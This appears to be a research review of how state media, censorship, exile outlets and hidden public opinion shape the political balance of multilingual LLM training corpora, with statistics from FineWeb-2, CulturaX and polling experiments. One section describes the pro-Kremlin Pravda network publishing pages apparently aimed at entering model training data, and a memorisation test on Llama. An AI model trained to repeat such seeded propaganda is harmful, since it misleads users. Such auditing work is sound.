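Take a population of N texts on a topic, of which the corpus includes n, and let f = n/N. For each text, R is 1 if the corpus includes it and 0 if not, and G is 1 if the text supports the view and 0 if not. The share of support in the corpus is the average of R × G divided by the average of R, which is f. Subtracting the share in the whole population leaves Cov(R, G)/f. This covariance equals the correlation ρ between R and G multiplied by their standard deviations, and the standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)). Therefore

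error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of G. Meng calls the three factors data quality, data quantity and problem difficulty. The correlation averages zero under random sampling, and it is positive if texts that support the view are more likely to get into the corpus. For a yes-or-no view, σ is largest when opinion is evenly split, at 0.5.

Suppose 100 million texts on a dispute are evenly split between two sides, and a corpus includes one million of them. Then f is 0.01 and the middle factor is about 9.95. If the correlation is 0.005, the error is 0.005 × 9.95 × 0.5, or about 2.5 percentage points. This happens if the crawler collects 1.05% of the texts on one side and 0.95% of those on the other.

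Meng also calculates how large a random sample would need to be to have the same typical error. This effective sample size is approximately

f / ((1 − f) × ρ²),

which here is about 400. The million texts are therefore worth about 400 random ones. An analyst who treated them as a random sample would report a margin of error of 0.1 points, when the actual error is 25 times as large.

Meng took the correlation of 0.005 from a survey about the 2016 US presidential election, in which Donald Trump's voters were slightly less likely than others to report their choice. With that correlation, answers from 2.3 million people, or 1% of eligible voters, are about as accurate as a random sample of 400. For a 1% sample of an evenly split population, the highest possible correlation is about 0.1, which would require a corpus with texts from only one side. A value of 0.005 looks negligible because people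 are used to correlations that can reach 1.

Collecting more data does little to reduce the error unless the corpus includes nearly everything. Even a dataset covering half the population (f = 0.5) has an effective sample size of at most 400 if the correlation ρ is 0.05. If the corpus and the population both grow a hundredfold while f and ρ stay the same, the error remains 2.5 points but the reported margin of error shrinks to a tenth of its former size. Meng summarizes this as "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves". *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) derives the same pattern in a study of the 2024 US election.

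Reducing the correlation helps much more, since halving it makes the effective sample four times as large. According to *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026), the correlation is the only one of the three factors that an analyst can control. A corpus builder would reduce it by changing which sites the crawler reaches or how much weight each site gets, rather than by downloading more pages from the same sites.

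Applying the formula to a corpus is harder than applying it to an election. Nobody can estimate ρ from the corpus alone, because R is 1 for every text in it. Pollsters can calculate ρ once officials have counted the votes, but nobody counts all the texts in a language, so even N is a guess. An analyst can still try several plausible values of ρ. With f at 1% and views split evenly, values of 0.001, 0.005 and 0.02 give errors of 0.5, 2.5 and 10 percentage points. If the target is speakers rather than texts, the analyst also has to count each person once, however much they wrote.

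Meng points out that the formula also assumes the recorded views are genuine. *Big data, big problems* (2021), which defends a large COVID-19 survey against critics who used Meng's method, takes this objection further. If some answers are inaccurate, a higher calculated correlation shows only that the total error is larger, not whether the survey reached an unrepresentative group or people gave inaccurate answers. People may well give inaccurate answers where criticising the government is dangerous.

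### Opinions that people hide

"Preference falsification", Timur Kuran's term for concealing one's political opinions out of fear of repression, can distort both sides of a comparison between a corpus and a population. People may lie to the pollsters who supply the benchmark, and writers whose text ends up in the corpus may praise a government they dislike.

Political scientists try to get around this in polls with list experiments. They split respondents at random into two groups. One group sees the names of three politicians, and the other sees the same three names plus Vladimir Putin's. Everyone says how many they support, but not which ones. Because the groups are otherwise alike, the difference between their average counts estimates the share of people who support Putin.

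In January 2015 the averages were 1.11 and 1.92, which implies that 81% of Russians supported Putin, compared with 86% when interviewers asked directly. In *Is Putin's popularity real?* (2017), Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues put support at about 80% and found little sign of lying. They repeated the experiments from 2020 to 2022 and found much wider gaps between the direct and indirect estimates. The table shows some of the results from their 2023 paper, *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?*.

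| Politician and date | Support, direct question | Support, list experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Putin, January 2015 | 86% | 81% |
| Putin, June 2021 | 69% | 46% and 48% (two lists) |
| Leonid Brezhnev, June 2021 | 61% | 39% |
| Alexei Navalny, March 2021 | 22% | 23% |
| Putin, June 2022 | 84% | 63% |
| Fidel Castro, June 2022 | 54% | 40% |

The drop in support for Putin may not mean that a fifth of Russians were lying about him, because support for Castro and Brezhnev also fell sharply. The researchers included both men as placebos, since Russians have little reason to lie about Castro or about Brezhnev, a Soviet leader who died in 1982. Frye and colleagues suspect artificial deflation, a tendency to undercount that grows with the length of the list. Other kinds of list did not solve the problem. When the researchers replaced politicians' names with everyday statements, the gap was 29 points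 for Putin and 31 for Castro.

They cautiously conclude that Putin was roughly as popular as the polls suggested. If fear explained the gaps, Russians would have to have been afraid to disown Castro but not to support Navalny, an opposition leader the authorities had just arrested. The researchers admit that deflation might differ between politicians, in which case they could not use their lists to establish anyone's popularity.

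List experiments on support for the Chinese Communist Party disagree even more. One, in a 2012–13 face-to-face survey, found distrust of the central government only 4 percentage points higher than direct questions did. Two online surveys in 2020, with about 2,000 respondents each, suggested far more concealment. When asked directly, about 94% of respondents supported Xi Jinping's leadership, but the list experiments put his support at 65% to 70%. Agreement that China's system of government is best was more than 85% in direct questions and just over 50% in the list experiments.

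The 2020 results could understate or overstate true support. Deflation as large as the Castro experiments found in Russia could account for most or all of the gap for Xi. But people who suspect that the government monitors online surveys may hide their views even when they only have to give a number, so true support could be lower still.

This uncertainty also applies to any estimate of a corpus's error. If Putin's true support in June 2022 was somewhere between 63% and 84%, a Russian corpus in which 75% of the opinions favoured him could overstate his support by up to 12 points or understate it by up to 9.

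People's opinions also depend partly on what they read about other people's opinions. In the *Endogenous Popularity* experiments, information about Putin's popularity changed Russians' own support for him, and the change appeared to be genuine. State media that report high approval ratings may therefore help to produce them, so speakers' opinions are not a benchmark independent of the published text.

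### Representing speakers or answering everyone alike

Even if developers could measure opinion perfectly, they would still have to decide whether a model should reproduce it. A model that reproduced the majority view among speakers of each language might give Russian and Ukrainian users opposite answers about Crimea.

Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how its models should behave, localisation in products such as ChatGPT cannot override the binding principles, except to comply with the law. Under *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (OpenAI, 2026), localisation may affect language or tone but "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented". If a law requires ChatGPT to omit something, the answer should state what kind of information is missing and why. OpenAI revised the Model Spec in October 2026, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model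 Spec*, judged the new version philosophically and practically similar to the old one.

If a policy of giving the same answer in every language works, a government can't get friendlier answers in its own language by publishing more text, and users who compare answers across languages find the same facts. But somebody has to decide what the common answer is. If it comes mainly from English text, people everywhere will get the English-speaking world's idea of which facts matter.

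The two aims conflict less if a model reports opinions instead of adopting them. Such a model can tell users in any language what Russians and Ukrainians each think about Crimea and why. To do that well, it needs text from both groups and some evidence of how common each view is, so a developer who wants uniform answers still has reason to want a representative corpus.

Research on pluralistic alignment looks for ways to build models that preserve disagreement instead of averaging it into one preferred answer. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, define three forms of it:

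- **Overton pluralism:** the model presents all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time.
- **Steerable pluralism:** the model answers faithfully from a perspective that someone specifies.
- **Distributional pluralism:** the model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would.

Only distributional pluralism requires a corpus to contain views in the same proportions as the target population. Sorensen and colleagues suggest pretraining on more text from that population. But what people write can differ from what they think, and many people write nothing. Sorensen and colleagues also note that a model matched to a population would often repeat harmful opinions if they were common there, and that nobody has settled which population a general-purpose assistant should match.

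Steerable pluralism requires enough text from each group, whatever the group's size, to keep the model from relying on stereotypes. Overton pluralism requires enough text to explain every reasonable view. The corpus with 58% support for the treaty could meet the Overton standard even if only 40% of speakers support the treaty.

Overton pluralism is the easiest of the three to combine with answering everyone alike, because every user can receive the same range of views. But someone still has to decide which views are reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues accept an answer if there is suggestive evidence for it or if "significant swaths of the population would agree", which again depends on which population is meant. If 60% of people in a country of three million hold a view, they make up about 0.02% of humanity. A worldwide threshold would probably exclude their view, while national thresholds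 would mean different answers in different countries.

Presenting several views can also create false balance by making a poorly supported view look equal to a well-supported one. Sorensen and colleagues propose stating how much support each view has, but in a repressive state nobody may know how much that is.

Developers can train models to present several views. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) does this with a single small model, whereas an earlier system needed separate models for different communities and another to summarise their output. There is less evidence on whether such models cover the views of particular countries. Wu and Bodhwani reviewed work available up to mid-October 2026 and found 29 papers that specified both a form of pluralism and the people whose views would count. Only four dealt with Overton pluralism, and none of those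 examined countries or subgroups separately.

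## How much state media each language's training text contains

State media are easier to count in a corpus than most other political sources because researchers already keep lists of state outlets and can search for their web addresses. By this count, state media supply from almost 0% to 18% of pages, depending on the language. The method misses state text that other websites copy, and Chinese web text contains a lot of this copied material.

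### Counting by web address

Li and colleagues took their list of outlets from State Media Monitor, a project that classifies state and public media worldwide. As *The World's State and Public Media Database* (2026) explains, the project's researchers ask whether the state provides most of an outlet's money, whether it owns the outlet or controls who runs it, and whether it shapes what the outlet reports. They use the answers to sort outlets into seven categories. Li and colleagues merged these into two, calling an outlet state-controlled if the state shapes its coverage and independent if it does not. The BBC therefore counts as independent, while a private newspaper can count as state-controlled if the government uses advertising or public contracts to influence its coverage.

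The database names companies and their channels but doesn't list web addresses consistently. The researchers had a language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, suggest an address for each newspaper, station and agency. They checked the suggestions by hand and searched for the right address when a suggestion failed. This gave them 1,183 addresses for 640 outlets in 173 countries.

The WorldStateMedia dataset contains every page with a matching address from FineWeb, which holds the English text, and FineWeb-2, which holds the rest. It includes only countries with more than 10,000 such pages and languages with more than 100,000 pages from all sources. It has 118 million articles from 136 countries in 114 languages, with about 79 million in English and 39 million in other languages.

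Many of the English articles are repeats, because Common Crawl often fetches the same page again and FineWeb removes duplicates only within each crawl. Counting each URL once leaves 21 million English articles but still 37 million in other languages. Training a model on all of FineWeb would therefore include the average English state-media article nearly four times.

### Shares by language

The table shows how much of each language's text in FineWeb-2 comes from any country's state media. The last column is the product of the previous two.

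| Language | Pages | State media, % of pages | State-controlled, % of state media | State-controlled, % of all pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 166,000 | 17.8 | 58.5 | 10.4 |
| Turkmen | 238,000 | 8.3 | 62.8 | 5.2 |
| Belarusian | 2.1 million | 7.8 | 59.9 | 4.7 |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 1.21 million | 7.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 586,000 | 7.0 | 95.5 | 6.7 |
| Khmer | 1.59 million | 6.8 | 85.1 | 5.8 |
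| Māori | 167,000 | 6.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Arabic | 62 million | 5.3 | 83.3 | 4.4 |
| Serbian (Cyrillic script) | 4.15 million | 5.1 | 99.9 | 5.1 |
| Turkish | 95.1 million | 3.4 | 91.4 | 3.1 |
| Russian | 699 million | 1.0 | 94.0 | 0.9 |
| Chinese | 636 million | 0.2 | 74.8 | 0.15 |

The languages with the highest shares of state media mostly have little text of any kind. State media account for about 30,000 pages in Uyghur and about 7 million in Russian, but those 7 million are only 1% of the Russian pages. Uyghur has far less text from other sources for a model to train on.

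A high share of state media doesn't by itself show that a corpus favours a government. Nynorsk, the less common of the two written forms of Norwegian, has almost the same share as Belarusian, but all of it comes from independent public broadcasting. The state that controls an outlet may also be a foreign one. Since 2025 the database has classed US-funded broadcasters such as Radio Free Asia as state-controlled, so some of the state-controlled text in Uyghur may be hostile to Beijing.

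The last column gives minimum figures for several languages, because some outlets have no label. Unlabelled outlets account for about two fifths of the state-media pages in Uyghur, Turkmen and Belarusian. If all the unlabelled Uyghur outlets were state-controlled, the state-controlled share of Uyghur text would be 17.8% instead of 10.4%.

The Serbian figures have a different problem. Serbia's state outlets have 991,000 non-English pages in FineWeb-2, but the shares in the table imply only about 250,000 state-media pages in Serbian. Most of the rest are probably labelled Bosnian, which is so similar to Serbian that a classifier can easily confuse the two. About a million state-media pages are labelled Bosnian, but Bosnia's own state outlets have only 93,000 non-English pages.

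### Weaknesses of a list of outlets

Li and colleagues measure state media's share of all the pages in a language, but say that news pages alone would be a better basis for comparison. State media's share of news pages would be larger than the shares in the table. The method also undercounts outlets that have changed their web addresses, and state media in countries such as India, where they are mainly radio and television.

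The researchers applied State Media Monitor's 2025 labels to every year since 2013, although control over an outlet can change. In the latest English crawls, 93% of state-media pages come from outlets classed as controlled under the 2025 labels, compared with 82% under the 2022 labels. In 2026, State Media Monitor reclassified Spain's national broadcaster, RTVE, as independent and removed nine Hungarian entries after Hungary's change of government in April. An audit using the 2026 list might find much less Hungarian state media in the same pages, even though journalists wrote them under the previous government.

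An outlet's label also doesn't describe the content of a particular article. *SWARM* (2026), a dataset of 2,183 search results in nine languages that people have checked for support of Russian propaganda, criticises labels based on an outlet's reputation rather than a document's content. Labelling by outlet counts a football report on a Kremlin-controlled site as state media, but not a private blog that repeats the Kremlin's case for annexing Crimea.

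### State wording on other websites

Waight and colleagues looked for text that matched the state's wording, rather than for pages from state websites. In their first study, they searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, about 189.5 million documents, for wording from two collections of articles. The first contains 530,694 articles from 2012 to 2022, printed in both Communist Party and commercial newspapers, that an earlier project had traced to central government scripts. The second contains 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Chinese leader Xi Jinping's ideas.

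The researchers divided each document into overlapping sequences of five words and compared the sequences using cosine similarity. If each sequence occurs only once in a document, the similarity of documents A and B is

(number of shared sequences) / √(sequences in A × sequences in B).

The score is 0 if two documents share no sequences and 1 if they share all of them. Two documents of 500 sequences each that have 100 in common score 100/500, or 0.2, which was the minimum for a match. A web page of 2,000 sequences that contains all of a 500-sequence article scores 500/√(2,000 × 500), or 0.5, so a full copy can count even when most of the page is other text. A page of the same length that contains only a fifth of the article scores 0.1 and does not count.

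To check the threshold, two research assistants independently read a sample of pairs and judged whether one text had copied from the other or both had copied from a third. For pairs scoring between 0.2 and 0.3, one assistant found copying in 85.6% of cases and the other in 94.8%. Pairs with higher scores had higher rates of copying. Some matches will therefore be false, but most involve copying.

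About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the total. The rate was higher for political subjects, ranging from 3.28% to 23.98% among documents that mention particular leaders or institutions. It was highest for plenums of the party's Central Committee. Documents about football and the weather matched at about the overall rate. The same procedure matched only 0.13% of the corpus to articles from Chinese Wikipedia, although that collection was similar in size.

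A match shows that two texts share wording, which doesn't necessarily mean they share an opinion. When the assistants compared the subjects of matched texts, they most often found no common focus, typically because the web page combined several pieces of content. Official Chinese writing also uses set phrases, which local officials and journalists repeat without copying any particular article. A critic's page that quotes a party document at length could also match. The 24% figure for plenums therefore doesn't mean that a quarter of those pages praise the party, but it does show how much of the language on the subject comes from the party.

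Only 12.2% of the matched documents came from government web addresses or from a list of 3,383 news sites in mainland China. The ten sites with the most matches include a party-owned news site in Beijing and the state news agency Xinhua, but also a biotechnology company, a machine manufacturer and a site for reading fiction. Together they account for about 21,000 matches, less than 1% of the total. The rest are spread across so many sites that a developer could not remove them by blocking a few addresses.

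### Why 0.2% and 1.64% can both be right

The two estimates for Chinese, 0.2% of pages in FineWeb-2 and 1.64% of documents in CulturaX, are not directly comparable because they measure different things in different corpora. FineWeb-2 has more than three times as many Chinese pages as CulturaX, and the two were filtered differently. The rate also varies by source within CulturaX. The study's web page, *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*, reports a match rate of 2.1% in mC4, one of those sources. This is above the overall CulturaX rate, so the rate must be lower in at least some of the others.

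The studies also count different publishers. Li and colleagues include every state's Chinese-language outlets, so their figure of 0.2%, or roughly 1.3 million pages, covers more than mainland China's state media. Mainland China's outlets have only 419,000 pages in all non-English languages combined, equivalent to less than 0.07% of the Chinese pages in FineWeb-2. Most of the Chinese-language state media must therefore come from elsewhere, such as Singapore, Hong Kong and Taiwan.

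The mainland figure is low partly because the list of outlets is short. State Media Monitor's *China* has 17 active entries, including eight central publications, the two national news agencies and the national broadcasting group. Waight and colleagues' list of news sites is about 200 times as long, although many of its sites may belong to the same few companies.

The two studies differ most in method. If only 12.2% of the matches in CulturaX are on known government or news sites, those matches make up 0.2% of the corpus (0.122 × 1.64%). The other 1.44% is on sites that a list of outlets would probably miss. The 0.2% figure equals Li and colleagues' estimate partly by coincidence, since the two teams searched for different sites.

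Neither figure fully includes government websites. Sites with addresses ending in gov.cn, plus chinacourt.org, supply 1.65% of the Chinese documents in CulturaX. This is almost the same as the share that matched state wording, but the two groups hardly overlap because few of the matches are on government sites. Together they make up about 3% of those documents, though many government pages are presumably routine notices.

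Both estimates probably understate the amount of Chinese state text. Waight and colleagues searched for text from only two collections. They found even more matches when they compared a 5% sample of the corpus with 7.2 million Xinhua articles and transcripts of the main television news. They did not repeat the search in other languages. The table's shares for Arabic or Belarusian may also be too low if private sites in those languages reprint state agencies' reports.

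### Russian and Ukrainian state media

Li and colleagues found about 53 English articles from Russia's state-controlled outlets for every one from Ukraine's. The broadcaster RT supplied nearly half of the Russian articles, and the news agency TASS and the Sputnik news service supplied most of the rest. Almost all the Ukrainian articles came from the news agency Ukrinform.

The Russian outlets also write about far more subjects than the Ukrainian ones. The researchers sorted the statements in these articles into 1,476 topics, and more than 1,100 contained only Russian statements. Russia dominated topics such as the Libyan civil war and the asylum of Edward Snowden, who leaked American intelligence documents. Ukrainian outlets concentrated on Ukrainian affairs, such as the war in the Donbas region and the Holodomor, the famine of the early 1930s. A model could learn Russia's position on many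 international questions that Ukraine's state media have not written about in English.

The two sides look much more equal in their own languages. There were fewer Ukrainian articles, but they yielded more statements each, so both sides had about 430,000 statements. Of the 247 topics, 197 had at least ten statements from each side.

This balance exists only among the analysed articles. Russian outlets have 6.22 million non-English pages in FineWeb-2, and Ukraine's state-controlled outlets have about 80,000. The comparison used only about 0.5% of the Russian pages and more than a fifth of the Ukrainian ones. In English, however, the full corpus has the same ratio as the analysed articles, about 53 to 1. The analysis of the native-language articles is good evidence of what each side writes about, but weak evidence of how much of each side's text a model would be trained on.

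The researchers also used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to compare the framing of the two sides' statements about Crimea, which were not labeled by country. In English, Russian outlets gave Sergey Aksyonov, the head of Crimea's Russian-backed administration, his official title and reported his policies, while Ukrainian outlets described him as the head of a "puppet government". On the 2014 referendum, the Russian side stressed turnout and procedure, while the Ukrainian side stressed pressure from the Russian military.

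The native-language articles differed in similar ways. Russian articles linked the leaders of the Crimean Tatars' Mejlis to extremism, while Ukrainian ones cited international rulings against Russia's treatment of the Mejlis. Russian articles about the canal that Ukraine closed after the annexation discussed Crimea's water shortage, while Ukrainian ones discussed infrastructure on the mainland. Hiding the countries' names probably did little to conceal the source, since the wording often reveals it. But the quoted statements support the model's description.

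### From a crawl to a trained model

In *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (2025), Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt searched Common Crawl for 326 websites that follow Chinese censorship rules, including government sites and state media, and found content from 325 of them. This shows that crawlers can reach nearly all of these sites, but one page was enough for a site to count, so the result doesn't show how much of their text Common Crawl contains.

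The Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that uses AI tools to publish millions of items, has attracted particular attention because it may be aimed at language models. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by DFRLab, the digital research lab of the American think tank Atlantic Council, found 37 of the network's English pages in Common Crawl in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The network's robots.txt file and sitemap (a directory of its pages) make it easy for crawlers to find everything.

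Even if all 40,000 pages had been in one monthly crawl of about two billion pages, they would have made up 0.002% of it. They could still matter on narrow topics that few other sites cover. FineWeb-2 can contain at most a little of this material, because its crawls end in April 2024.

The lab could not test whether any model had trained on the Pravda pages. It used Llama 3.1 405B, a large downloadable model from Meta whose training data ends in December 2023, before the network published most of its text. The lab instead gave the model the openings of older articles and checked whether it produced the rest.

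The model reproduced almost word for word a January 2023 RT article that promoted a false story about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times that year. The near-verbatim match is strong evidence that the text was in the training data, although the model might have learned it from copies on other sites. The lab did not get this result for Reliable Russian News, part of a Russian influence operation called Doppelgänger, even though Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of its pages.

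DFRLab rightly concludes that a text's presence in Common Crawl does not guarantee that a model will train on it, since developers filter their data. But the failed test does not show that Meta removed these pages, because models can recite only a small part of their training text. Waight and colleagues cite an estimate of 1% for one model with 6 billion parameters.

Technical accidents can also keep propaganda out of training text. The lab examined Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms that distributes state media under other names. Its sites load each article with a program that runs in the reader's browser. Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run such programs, so the copies the lab checked contained no article text.

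DFRLab predicts that the Pravda material will almost certainly skew future models, especially outside English. It counted only pages from the English site and could not test a model trained on them, which is too little evidence for that much confidence. The prediction is plausible for other languages with little competing text, but checking it would require counting the network's pages in those languages.

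### Why there is so much of it

Governments publish to persuade people, so they usually make their text free to read. Waight and colleagues point out that state-owned outlets have escaped much of the financial pressure on newspapers in democracies, many of which charge readers or block AI companies' crawlers. Most of this state text was not written for machines. Brandon Stewart, a co-author of the study, said in an announcement by the Princeton School of Public and International Affairs (2026) that states' efforts to shape public discussion can influence language models "sometimes unintentionally".

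State text is also repeated across many pages, which makes a model more likely to memorise it. When the Chinese government sends newspapers a script, many of them print the same passages, and other websites then copy from the newspapers. Removing near-duplicate pages does not remove all of this repetition. Waight and colleagues found their 3.1 million matches in CulturaX after its builders had already removed near-duplicates. Most of the matching pages contain only sections of state text, so a program that removes nearly identical pages would keep them.

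Censorship increases the state's share without adding any text. Ahmed et al. use the term "sanitized content" for what remains after officials delete or alter text and writers censor themselves.

Ahmed and colleagues trained a program to recognise Chinese text from censored sources, and it was right 91% of the time. Censorship therefore has a detectable effect on the text, although the program may also have picked up other differences between censored and uncensored sources.

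Counting state-media pages cannot measure how much censorship shifts the balance of views in a corpus. Suppose state media publish 100 pages on a policy, all in favour, and citizens publish 900, half in favour and half critical. Support appears in 550 of the 1,000 pages, or 55%. If censors delete 400 of the critical pages, support rises to 550 of 600, or 92%, while state media's share of the pages rises only from 10% to 17%. If a developer then removed every state-media page, 450 of the remaining 500 pages, or 90%, would still be supportive.

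## Exile, diaspora and foreign-funded outlets

Critics censored at home can often still publish from abroad. They write in the same language, so a crawler may collect their text alongside the government's. But business owners, religious movements and foreign governments also publish in that language from outside its home country.

### Who publishes from abroad

Exile newsrooms are staffed by journalists who had to leave a country to keep reporting on it. A well-known example is Meduza, which Russian journalists founded in Latvia in 2014. Such newsrooms matter more as independent media disappear at home. Novaya Gazeta closed in November 2026 under state pressure, according to *Russia's most famous independent newspaper has shut down* (Maynes, 2026).

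Community outlets for emigrants vary widely in their politics. Among Chinese-language newspapers in the United States, Sing Tao is generally friendly to Beijing, and its American company registered as a foreign agent in 2021. The Epoch Times is fiercely hostile to the Chinese Communist Party. Followers of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, founded the paper in 2000. Some political organisations also publish their own news. The People's Mojahedin, an exiled group that wants to overthrow Iran's Islamic Republic, does so in Persian.

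Foreign-funded broadcasters are services that one state funds in the language of another. The United States funds Radio Free Asia, which publishes in languages including Uyghur, Tibetan and Mandarin, and Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty (RFE/RL), whose Russian service is Radio Svoboda. It also runs Voice of America (VOA), which has a Persian service. Britain, Germany and France have similar broadcasters.

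Many of these services employ exiles, but they depend on a foreign government for funding. US law requires officials to respect the broadcasters' professional independence. But Rogers (2026), the nominee to run the agency that oversees them, told the Senate that they can be "indispensable instruments of American foreign policy".

### Foreign broadcasters in the page counts

Li and colleagues' count of state media has no category for exile or community outlets, so it doesn't measure their share of any language's text. It lists foreign-funded broadcasters under the country that pays for them. They publish one table of pages by language and another by owning country, but no table by both together. Comparing the two tables still gives a good deal of information about who owns the pages.

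For example, all of Iran's state outlets in the dataset are labelled state-controlled, so a Persian page from an outlet labelled independent must come from another country's broadcaster, such as the BBC or Germany's Deutsche Welle. The same reasoning applies to the other languages below. The page numbers are estimates from rounded percentages, and the last column covers the home state's pages in every language except English.

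| Language | State-media pages | From independent outlets | Non-English pages of the main home state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hausa | 40,000 | 39,000 (97%) | Nigeria: 323 |
| Pashto | 38,000 | 26,000 (69%) | Afghanistan: 18,300 |
| Amharic | 28,000 | 16,000 (56%) | Ethiopia: 17,000 |
| Persian | 530,000 | 115,000 (22%) | Iran: 496,000 |
| Russian | 7 million | 290,000 (4%) | Russia: 6.2 million |

Nearly all the state media text in Hausa, a major language of Nigeria and Niger, comes from foreign outlets. A model trained on it would draw partly on European broadcasters' coverage of Nigerian politics. In Russian, the Kremlin's outlets far outnumber foreign ones. The independent Russian pages may include some from public broadcasters in neighbouring countries with Russian-speaking minorities.

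The Uyghur figures are harder to interpret. About 17,000 state-media pages come from outlets labelled state-controlled, a label that covers both Chinese and American outlets. These pages could be mostly Chinese or mostly American, since China has 419,000 non-English pages in the dataset and the United States has 208,000, enough for either to have supplied them all. About 12,000 more state-media pages have no label. They almost certainly come from other countries, because practically all the Chinese and American pages in the dataset are labelled. Kazakhstan and Turkey are plausible sources, since both have Uyghur communities and many unlabelled pages.

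About 63,000 of the state-media pages in Belarusian, or 38%, are unlabelled, and they probably come from a foreign-funded critic of the Belarusian government. Belarusian, Russian and American outlets are unlikely sources because they all have labels. Polish state media have about 117,000 unlabelled non-English pages, at most about 18,000 of them in Polish. The most likely source is Belsat, a channel that Poland's public television launched in 2007 for viewers in Belarus and that is critical of the Belarusian president, Alexander Lukashenko.

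The dataset probably undercounts American broadcasters. RFE/RL publishes in 27 languages, and many of its services have their own websites. The American addresses that Li and colleagues show include RFE/RL's main English site but not Radio Svoboda's separate site, which covered the recent US elections for Russian readers in *Выборы в США* (2026).

The "state-controlled" label is also misleading for these pages, because every American page in FineWeb-2 was published before the label changed in 2025. State Media Monitor's *U.S. Agency for Global Media (USAGM)* (2025) classed the agency that oversees the American broadcasters as independent from 2022 to 2024 and as state-controlled from 2025. It bases the current label on reports that government-appointed managers interfered in VOA's editorial decisions.

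The label also applies only to VOA and the Office of Cuba Broadcasting, which the government runs directly. Radio Free Asia and RFE/RL are separate non-profit companies, and State Media Monitor says they need their own assessments. Li and colleagues gave the whole agency one label, so any Radio Free Asia pages in the "controlled" Uyghur text are labeled that way because of later events at a different broadcaster.

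### Arabic news from outside the Arab world

Some Arabic news corpora list their sources by outlet, which makes the foreign share easier to calculate. OSIAN, a corpus of international Arabic news, contains articles crawled from 31 outlets in March 2018, and the selection was meant to be balanced. The table groups the article counts reported in *A Large and Diverse Arabic Corpus for Large Language Models* (Ali, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2022).

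| Source | Articles | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Outlets based in Arab countries | 1,955,120 | 55.7% |
| International sites, including the UN, Reuters, Euronews and Sputnik | 693,629 | 19.7% |
| Al-Alam (Iran) | 344,011 | 9.8% |
| Deutsche Welle (Germany) | 117,261 | 3.3% |
| CNN Arabic (United States) | 113,557 | 3.2% |
| Two Turkish sites | 76,638 | 2.2% |
| France 24 | 74,718 | 2.1% |
| Sites for Arabic speakers in Australia, Canada and Sweden | 68,539 | 2.0% |
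| RT Arabic (Russia) | 57,238 | 1.6% |
| British and Chinese sites | 12,051 | 0.3% |

About 44% of the articles come from outside the Arab world, but only 2% come from sites for emigrants. Most of the foreign text belongs to governments, international organisations and large media companies, which had no common position on Arab politics. In 2018 Iran and Russia were fighting for Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, while France and Germany wanted him to leave office. Iran's Al-Alam has three times as many articles in OSIAN as CNN Arabic and six times as many as RT Arabic.

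The mix depends heavily on which outlets the builders choose. A second corpus, from April 2019, contains 907,103 articles from five outlets. RT supplied 41% of them, and Al Jazeera, the only Arab outlet, supplied 27%. A third corpus contains only articles from newspapers and a news agency in eight Arab countries. Ali and colleagues combined all three with web crawls to train an Arabic model. OSIAN made up less than 1% of their 500 gigabytes of text, so RT Arabic's share of the whole was tiny. Its share of the text about the Syrian war would have been larger, but it can't be calculated from these figures.

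Foreign material in Arabic text may affect more than politics. In *Having Beer after Prayer?*, Naous, Ryan and colleagues (2023) found that early models often completed Arabic sentences with Western names and foods even where the context called for Arab ones. They suspected that Western content in Arabic corpora was a major cause.

### What a Chinese expatriate site republishes

Counting a community site as a single source can hide where its text comes from. Wenxue City, which Chinese exchange students in the United States founded in 1998, is one of the most popular Chinese-language news sites in North America. Its news section republishes articles from other outlets, and its founder has said that most of its articles come from official Chinese outlets. Critics have alleged that the Chinese government helps to fund the site.

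To test whether a Chinese expat news site favours Beijing, Stanford University researchers collected all 41,861 news articles it posted between January 2019 and August 2020. Their paper, *Chinese Expat News Site Resists CCP Influence*, traces at least 19.0% of them to publicly funded Western media and 16.4% to Chinese state media or Beijing-friendly outlets. The most frequent named sources were Radio France Internationale (2,779 articles) and Voice of America (2,114). Radio Free Asia had 1,241 and Deutsche Welle 1,053.

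The 16.4% figure is probably too low. The site credits many articles only to "General News", which the researchers counted separately. When they traced 100 of these articles, a third came from two outlets with ties to the Communist Party. But 54 of the 100 had nothing to do with politics, and none openly supported the party.

The researchers also read random samples of 100 articles each, whose headlines mentioned politically sensitive subjects. Of the 100 about the party or Xi Jinping, 81 were critical, 10 neutral and 9 favourable. Of the 100 mentioning Hong Kong, where large protests took place in 2019, 38 favoured the protesters, 41 were neutral, 8 were friendly to the party and 13 were unrelated to the protests.

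Stanford could not rule out Chinese funding of Wenxue City, but its evidence against a pro-Beijing slant is strong for this period. VOA and Radio Free Asia alone supplied 8% of the site's articles, yet an audit based on web addresses would classify it as a private website. Measuring these broadcasters' share of Chinese text would require searching for their wording on other sites, as Waight and colleagues did for Chinese state text.

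### The cuts at Voice of America and Radio Free Asia

In March 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the agency behind the American broadcasters to shrink to the legal minimum. VOA stopped broadcasting, and the agency put more than a thousand employees on leave. By October 2026 VOA was broadcasting in eight languages, down from 49 before the order. Its main website resumed posting that month after a gap of nearly 19 months, with English translations of stories from the remaining services, according to the *Timeline of the VOA shutdown* kept by #SaveVOA, a campaign to restore the broadcaster.

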